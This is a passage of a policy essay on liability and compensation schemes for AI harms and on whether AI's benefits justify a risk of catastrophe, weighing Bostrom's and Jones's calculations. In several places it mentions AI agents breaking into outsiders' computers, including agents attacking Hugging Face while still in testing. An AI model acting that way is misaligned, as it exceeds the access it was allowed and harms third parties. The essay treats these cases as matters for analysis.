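The jury would also have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, for which there are only personal judgments. The charge in the hospital example is 5,000 times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the loss, although courts may consider harm that could have happened. A developer that expected to pay billions would also have a strong reason to conceal a break-in the victim had not noticed, unless courts reduced the charge for firms that reported themselves.

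AI policy researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. His case is strong for accidents that a company can pay for, because liability gives the company a reason to use everything it knows about its own model, while a regulator can only enforce tests it has thought of. For larger risks, his critics have the better case, because a company can't pay damages beyond what it has.

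### Bills to extend product liability

The main bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, is less ambitious than Weil's plan. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2937* (2025), defines AI systems as products and would let injured people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect. For a dangerous defect, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care" and the victim had bought nothing from it. Cutter lost on both points in the Gottsdanker case.

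The bill would also stop companies from using their terms and conditions to escape liability. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business using the system could have to pay instead.

But the bill might not cover much residual risk. Someone who sues over a defective design normally has to show that the developer could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". If courts applied the same test to the strict liability claim, a victim could lose because nobody yet knows how to build a safer model. Under the bill, courts would also judge a defect as of the time of "sale or distribution", so the bill poorly fits models that break into other people's computers while still in testing.

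Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined the bill's sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *S2937*. The bill had not moved past introduction by 3 August, when the law firm Steptoe updated its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Several similar proposals are at an even earlier stage. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would also make developers strictly liable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, allow the government to block models, and override state AI laws. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue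 Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that later that month, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, partly in response to hacking by AI agents. The proposals' prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists company liability among the party's plans.

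### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed to move liability the other way. Her RISE Act, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would protect a developer from liability when its AI system makes an error while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. If a doctor relied on an AI system that recommended the wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer.

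To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a description of how it trained and tested the system, the instructions that shape its behaviour, and its known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after discovering a serious new fault, and would lose its immunity for harm that a late update caused. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

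This is much narrower than the PREP Act's immunity, which covers doctors as well as manufacturers. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis denied that it was "blanket immunity". A company hacked by AI agents could still sue the developer, because it was not a professional's client. The bill mainly targets concealment, so a developer that disclosed a common and dangerous fault could keep its immunity without showing that the system did more good than harm. Injured clients would have no fund to turn to if the professional could not pay.

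The RISE Act had not advanced beyond its introduction as of August 2026, when Steptoe still listed its status as "introduced". AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) shows no cosponsors and no action after the bill was introduced on 12 June 2025. The act was supposed to take effect in December 2025.

California's SB 813 became law without its protection for developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The 1986 vaccine law gives manufacturers a similar presumption about their warnings, but they get it by meeting the FDA's requirements rather than a private certifier's.

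Legislators removed the presumption before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires a state agency to set standards for independent AI auditors by January 2028. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a jury can consider a good audit and still find against the developer. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

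### A no-fault fund for AI experiments

The proposal closest to the vaccine fund concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which a government lets selected firms test new products on real customers under supervision, with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator started the first in 2015. *Who Foots the Bill?*, a 2025 paper by the independent researcher Ha-Chi Tran, found that existing sandboxes mostly leave participating firms to pay for any harm. Utah's law expressly excludes the state from liability.

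Tran thinks this is unfair to victims and to small firms. A victim often proves negligence by showing that a firm broke a safety rule, which is harder if the government has suspended the rule. Several companies may have supplied the data, the model and the finished product, and perhaps none of them can explain what went wrong. Tran also argues that the government shares responsibility for the result because it designed and supervised the experiment.

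Under Tran's plan, a state-financed fund would compensate people harmed by sandbox experiments. Claimants would have to show that the AI system caused the harm, but would not have to prove fault, negligence or a defect. Strict liability would continue alongside the fund. Each country would decide the details, including how much to pay and what would count as proof.

The plan's weak point is that claimants would still have to prove cause, though not fault. Tran argues that the opacity of AI systems makes both hard to establish. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have helped claimants by making companies disclose evidence and sometimes shifting the burden of proof, but withdrew it in February 2025. The EU kept its revised product liability law, which covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it.

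The American vaccine programme handles uncertain causes with its injury table, which relies on when the symptoms began. An AI table would need other evidence. These are some entries it might contain:

| Possible injury | Evidence that could justify presuming the cause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent damages an outsider's computers | Records showing the agent in the system just before the damage | The developer holds many of the records |
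| A patient is poisoned by a dose that an AI system recommended | The recommendation, the prescription and typical signs of an overdose | The doctor also made a decision |
| A user attempts suicide after talking to a chatbot | Recent messages in which the chatbot encouraged it | The user may have been at risk already |
| A biased hiring system rejects a qualified applicant | A higher rejection rate for people in the same group | A fair system would also have rejected some of them |

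The first entry would work best, because computer records can connect an AI agent to a break-in more clearly than a medical file can connect a vaccine to a seizure. But the fund would need the power to demand the developer's logs, because the victim of a break-in would not have access to them as a vaccine claimant does to her own medical file.

The hiring entry would be much less precise. Suppose a biased system rejects 300 of 1,000 qualified women and a fair one would have rejected 200. As with vaccine injuries of uncertain cause, a fund that presumed causation would pay all 300 women for 100 wrongful rejections, while one that required ordinary proof would pay none. Tran also worries about disinformation and the loss of privacy across whole societies, but a fund that pays individuals is badly suited to harms with no identifiable victim.

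### What AI lacks that vaccines had

The 1986 fund covered products that the FDA had already approved. No American regulator approves frontier models, and the 2026 executive order asks only for voluntary tests. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not create a general requirement for approval. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-September and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

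Vaccines also have a small residual risk that doctors can measure, so a modest tax on each dose can pay for the injuries. Nobody has comparable measurements for frontier models. A hospital could measure how often an AI system misreads a scan, and a fund for that system might then set a sensible levy. Counting break-ins per million tasks is much harder, because victims may not notice them and each new model behaves differently.

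The third condition was a public recommendation, which supported the reciprocity argument for compensation. No government has asked people to accept the risks of frontier AI for one another's sake. Tran points out that governments promote sandboxes as a public benefit, which is a weaker version of the same request. But Hugging Face did not accept a risk for the public good when OpenAI's agents attacked it. OpenAI and its customers stood to gain from that work, so it seems fairer for them to pay than for taxpayers to. The case for publicly funded compensation would be stronger if a government required hospitals or power companies to use a particular model.

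Congress also acted in 1986 because lawsuits had left the country with very few vaccine makers. There is no similar shortage of AI developers, and Tran concedes that liability rules have not yet been shown to hold back innovation. Regulatory sandboxes come closest to meeting the conditions for a no-fault fund, because a regulator at least chooses the firms and supervises the tests.

### Why a fund cannot cover catastrophe

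A compensation fund collects small payments from many people to compensate the few who are injured. The vaccine fund has enough money for thousands of injuries that happen separately. If AI companies paid $100 billion a year into a similar fund, it would take 1,000 years to reach $100 trillion, ignoring interest. A government could try to borrow the money, but its taxpayers and lenders would be among the victims. Compensation also helps only while other people can still supply what the victims need, and nobody would be left to receive it after human extinction.

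The Common Dreams article concludes that only advance regulation can deal with such harm. That is right about compensation but too dismissive of liability, since insurance premiums and damages for near misses could make a developer more careful before a catastrophe. Neither would stop a developer willing to take the risk, so a government would still need the power to halt a dangerous model. The article also proposes that licences require compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms", but no fund could be large enough for the worst harms that developers themselves describe.

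## Can very large benefits justify a risk of catastrophe?

No fund could pay for the worst harms that AI developers describe, so the case for risking them depends on the benefits. Several leading figures in AI put the chance of disaster between 10 and 25 percent. Some of them keep building AI because they expect it to cure diseases that kill millions of people a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have each calculated how large a risk such benefits could justify. Their answers range from almost zero to 97 percent, depending mainly on how much AI would lengthen people's lives and on whose lives count.

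### The odds and the promise

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. He disliked the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that he was more interested in the 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well". Two years earlier he put the risk at "maybe 10% or 20%" in an interview with Fortune (2023).

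Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of human extinction as 10 to 20 percent and Elon Musk's as up to 20 percent. An estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly" is not directly comparable, because it could include disasters that most people survive.

Amodei hopes for a century of medical progress within a decade. He has said that his father's death drives both his hurry to obtain AI's benefits and his warnings about its risks (Fortune, 2025). He has also complained that everyone assumes AI's optimists and pessimists are exaggerating, and that nobody asks what would follow if they were right (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). If both are right, someone has to decide whether the medical benefits justify the risk.

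### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom is best known for arguing that humanity should take great care to avoid extinction, because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient may die during the surgery, but she will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing to build superintelligence isn't safe either.

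His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people would still die from accidents and other rare causes, but they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone at once, which is true for any risk below 97.1 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3 percent.

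A gamble can raise life expectancy even if hardly anyone would accept it. A person with a 90 percent chance of dying tomorrow and a 10 percent chance of living 1,400 years has a life expectancy of 140 years, but few healthy people would give up 40 fairly secure years for that. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore adds a version of his calculation in which extra years matter less to people who already have many, each successive year counts 3 percent less, and life after superintelligence is twice as good. In this version, if waiting would not make AI any safer, he would still launch at a 50 percent risk, but not at 80 percent.

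### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts with the benefit of becoming richer. Economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. If a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption, running AI for another year brings an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so it is worthwhile. As people become richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is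 12 percent from the start, so they should never use AI.

How soon people would stop running AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Economists measure this with a number that Jones calls curvature. At a curvature of 1, known as logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. In Jones's example, people would then run AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and people would stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk.

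An illustrative calculation like Jones's shows why the difference is so large. Suppose death is worth 0 and life at today's consumption is worth 6. If AI multiplies consumption by *c*, life is worth 6 + ln *c* with logarithmic utility and 7 − 1/*c* with a curvature of 2. AI is worth using if the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the richer life exceeds 6. If consumption rises tenfold, the highest acceptable risk is 28 percent (2.30/8.30) with logarithmic utility and 13 percent (0.9/6.9) with a curvature of 2.

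| Consumption after AI | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times today's | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Just under 100% | 14% |

With a curvature of 2, no amount of wealth can raise the value of life above 7, so none can justify a risk above one in seven. With logarithmic utility, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction if the promised wealth is large enough. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and most people would probably agree. If Amodei's 25 percent referred to extinction, that risk would be just acceptable for a tenfold gain under logarithmic utility, but nearly twice the limit for the same gain with a curvature of 2.

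### Longer lives and future generations

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does, because extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Suppose AI doubles everyone's remaining years and multiplies consumption by 10. With a curvature of 2, the good outcome is then worth 2 × 6.9 = 13.8, and the highest acceptable risk rises from 13 to 57 percent. Jones's figure rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. His limits are lower because he gives less weight to later years and assumes that people would become richer even without AI.

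Counting future generations usually has the opposite effect. Suppose nine more generations of the same size will follow the present one, and ordinary growth would make them 10 times richer than people today. AI would then enrich only the present generation, but extinction would deprive all ten generations of their lives. Without AI, the total is 6 + 9 × 6.9 = 68.1. With AI it is 69, so the highest acceptable risk is 0.9/69, or 1.3 percent.

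This result reverses if AI also lengthens the lives of all ten generations. In one version of Jones's model, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because endless generations would gain from the lower death rate. He assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at today's level forever. That is hard to believe, since medicine was lengthening lives long before modern AI existed. If ordinary medicine would eventually have given later generations the same long lives, AI's advantage again goes mainly to people alive now:

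| Assumptions, with a curvature of 2 and a tenfold gain in consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Present generation only | 13% |
| Present generation only, and AI doubles lives | 57% |
| Ten generations | 1.3% |
| Ten generations, and only AI could ever double lives | 51% |
| Ten generations, and medicine would double later generations' lives anyway | 6% |

Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends heavily on leaving future people out. He says so openly and does not claim to have shown what would be best all things considered. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom argues that these caveats are not enough, because policymakers may adopt the conclusion without its conditions. He adds that many people alive today care about future generations, so even an account limited to the interests of present people is incomplete if it ignores that concern.

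### Consent

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would expose everyone to the same risk, including healthy people and those who had said no.

The philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson argues that people may impose a risk on someone only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits that person. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also gets to drive. AI might satisfy this condition if its cures reached everyone. But nothing obliges developers to ensure that they do, and the history of rotavirus vaccines suggests that the poorest people could wait years for them.

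In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time, so small gains to billions of people cannot add up to outweigh one person's death. This makes higher incomes a poor reason to risk lives, at least where people are already comfortable. The theory is less damaging to Bostrom's argument, because a patient dying of cancer has as strong a claim to survive as someone whom AI might kill.

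Johann Frick, a philosopher who develops Scanlon's theory, uses an imaginary choice between vaccines to show when a deadly risk can be fair. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed, but about 1,000 children will die. If nobody knows which children will die, Frick thinks that officials may choose the second vaccine, because they can truthfully tell each child that it offered the better prospect. If a test had already identified the 1,000 who would die, officials could not say this to them.

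Frick's reasoning could justify AI's risks, but only if AI improved the prospects of each person it endangered. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's simple method, an 80-year-old with 9 years left should accept a risk of up to 69 percent (1 − 9/29), but a 10-year-old with 70 years left should accept no more than 22 percent (1 − 70/90). A launch with a 25 percent risk would therefore raise the 80-year-old's life expectancy and lower the child's. Both would gain on average if AI added more than a thousand years, so the argument depends on the most speculative of the promised benefits.

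The risk people should accept also depends on their income. In the calculation with a curvature of 2, someone with half the average consumption should accept a 26 percent risk for a tenfold gain, while someone with twice the average should accept only 6 percent. Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict in these ways. He notes that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, including many who are old, sick or poor, would make the best launch date earlier. Many of these people might prefer an earlier launch, but neither Bostrom nor the developers have asked them.

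Haggstrom concedes that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent risk of death by 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey that tests this, and a dying person might answer differently from a healthy one.

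Stopping superintelligence could also harm people without their consent. If it could save today's cancer patients, some of them would die because of the delay. This objection has some force, but medicine does not treat withholding a possible cure the same way as imposing a risk. Researchers may not test a new drug on healthy people without their consent, even if a dying patient needs it. The patient can volunteer for the trial without endangering anyone else, whereas a risk of extinction falls on everyone.

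Legislatures can consent on behalf of a whole country, but they are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. This slowness is a reason to give legislatures more time, but Amodei's company is one of those leaving them little time.

### No second attempt

A vaccine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring each recipient will injure about 100 people in every million. Doctors can notice the first few cases and officials can stop the vaccinations, as they did with RotaShield after about 1.5 million doses. With a 1 in 10,000 risk of human extinction, almost certainly nobody would be harmed. But if extinction did happen, there might be no early cases to warn people, and nobody would survive to change the rules.

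Jones's calculation does not account for this difference. He treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people find extinction worse and that taking their view would lower the acceptable risk. They have good reason to find it worse, because survivors can rebuild, have children and learn from the disaster, much as Congress strengthened drug law after thalidomide.

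Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the share of people expected to die. His 97 percent limit would then allow a launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, as long as the other three lived for 1,400 years each. Those three would live 4,200 years in total, compared with 4,000 for all 100 people without AI. Hardly anyone would call that a success, so a rise in average life expectancy is not enough by itself to justify a launch.

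Extinction caused by AI would also be hard to place in the categories that lawyers use for vaccine injuries. *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury* (Apolinsky and Van Detta, 2010) sorts the risks of vaccines into six classes, according to whether anyone knows of the risk, how likely it is and whether reasonable care could remove or discover it. Legislators could then choose a suitable rule for each class. With AI, people know of the danger of extinction but not how likely it is or whether any amount of care would remove it.

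### Unknown odds

Estimates of the risk of disaster fall on both sides of the limits that Jones's method produces. For a tenfold gain in consumption and a curvature of 2, a 10 percent risk is acceptable and a 20 percent risk is not. Hinton's guess is 10 to 20 percent, so the decision depends on where in that range the risk lies. Jones's own examples use two annual risks that he calls "completely made up", and switching from one to the other changes his advice from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all.

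Safety tests might not settle whether the benefits justify the risk. Bostrom models tests in which a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. He notes that such tests can reveal a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In ten independent tests, a system with a 10 percent risk would fail at most once 74 percent of the time, and a system with a 20 percent risk would do equally well 38 percent of the time. A drug company can recruit thousands more patients to distinguish such risks, but an AI company has no past superintelligences from which to estimate them.

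Doubt about the risk does not make it smaller. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 or 40 percent should act as if it were 21 percent, well above the 13 percent limit. The benefits are uncertain too. Before the government licensed Salk's polio vaccine in 1955, a field trial had shown that it worked, and a surgeon can tell a heart patient how many earlier patients survived. Nobody has shown that AI will multiply incomes by 10 or double lifespans. Under the rule that let Frances Kelsey hold up thalidomide, AI developers would have to prove their case, and they could not yet do so.

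The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned against choosing policies by their worst possible outcome. Every policy has a worst case, and a permanent ban on advanced AI might leave the world without a cure in a far deadlier pandemic than COVID-19. A rule against any step that could end in catastrophe would therefore forbid both building AI and banning it. Sunstein does allow more caution when a danger is extreme and nobody can estimate its probability, and AI may be such a case. His warning is a better argument against a permanent ban than against a delay, because a delay would give up much less.

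### The alternatives to launching now

Jones and Bostrom both start their basic calculations by comparing dangerous AI with no AI. A drug regulator would also compare a new drug with the other available treatments. Vioxx lost most of its appeal once doctors considered an older painkiller taken with a cheap drug to protect the stomach, and AstraZeneca's vaccine was a poor choice for a young adult who could soon get Pfizer's.

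The first alternative is ordinary economic growth. In Jones's richer model, the 14 percent limit for unlimited wealth falls to 7 percent if consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, because people would get part of the benefit anyway.

Narrower AI, built for tasks such as designing drugs, is another possibility. Suppose that superintelligence would multiply consumption by 10 with a 10 percent risk of extinction, while narrower systems would multiply it by 5 with a 1 percent risk. With a curvature of 2, superintelligence is worth 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.2, which is better than today's 6 but worse than narrower AI, at 0.99 × 6.8 = 6.7. A company could therefore truthfully claim that superintelligence had a favourable balance compared with no AI, even though narrower AI would be the better choice.

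Bostrom accepts a version of this point. If people became confident that some other advance would soon cut age-related decline by 90 percent, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today would live to see it. Waiting those 50 years would then cause fewer extra deaths than waiting 10 years would now.

Developers can also spend more on safety. Jones uses a value of about $10 million for an American life, which makes removing a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) lists a separate paper on how much society should spend to reduce the danger.

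Very large benefits can justify some risk of catastrophe in principle, but only if people could not obtain those benefits more safely by waiting or by building something less powerful. No developer has shown that this is the case.

### How long a delay is worth

People would die while waiting for superintelligence, and a simple example shows how to weigh those deaths against the benefit of a safer launch. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone and that ten years of safety work would halve the risk. To make the best possible case for speed, suppose also that a successful launch would immediately prevent all other deaths. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, and roughly 62 million die each year.

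| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths while waiting | 0 | 620 million |
| Expected deaths from the launch | 1,660 million | 770 million |
| Total | 1,660 million | 1,390 million |

The delay saves about 270 million lives on average, even without counting future generations. Halving a 20 percent risk would justify a delay of up to about 15 years, halving a 10 percent risk about 7 years, and halving a 2 percent risk about 16 months. These limits are probably too short, because new treatments would take years to test and distribute, so an early launch would save fewer people than the example assumes.

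Bostrom usually recommends shorter delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about 8 months if the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. His formula is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. Waiting continues to pay until another year of ordinary deaths costs more than another year of safety work saves.

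He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But the 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to only about 0.75 percent of the population a year, because most people alive today are still far from old age. Putting that rate into his formula lengthens the 8-month delay to about 11 years. The correction is rough, since the death rate will rise as these people age, but it suggests that a short delay would do much less harm than his model implies.

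Such results are generally fragile. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, and an update in August 2025 reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases where it had not been in the original.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours building it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before wide release, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against building it quickly, because it showed that a system can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

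His warnings about badly designed pauses are more persuasive. Work might move to secret military projects or to less careful countries. Hardware might keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, in which case the benefits would never arrive. He prefers a pause by the leading developer, which would end when a rival caught up, but he notes that the leader is only a few months ahead. By his own figures, a pause of a few months would be far too short if the risk is high and safety work is slow.

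Financial pressure makes even a short pause harder. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of that spending. The company would have to keep paying during a pause, and its new shareholders would have a reason to oppose one even if waiting saved lives.
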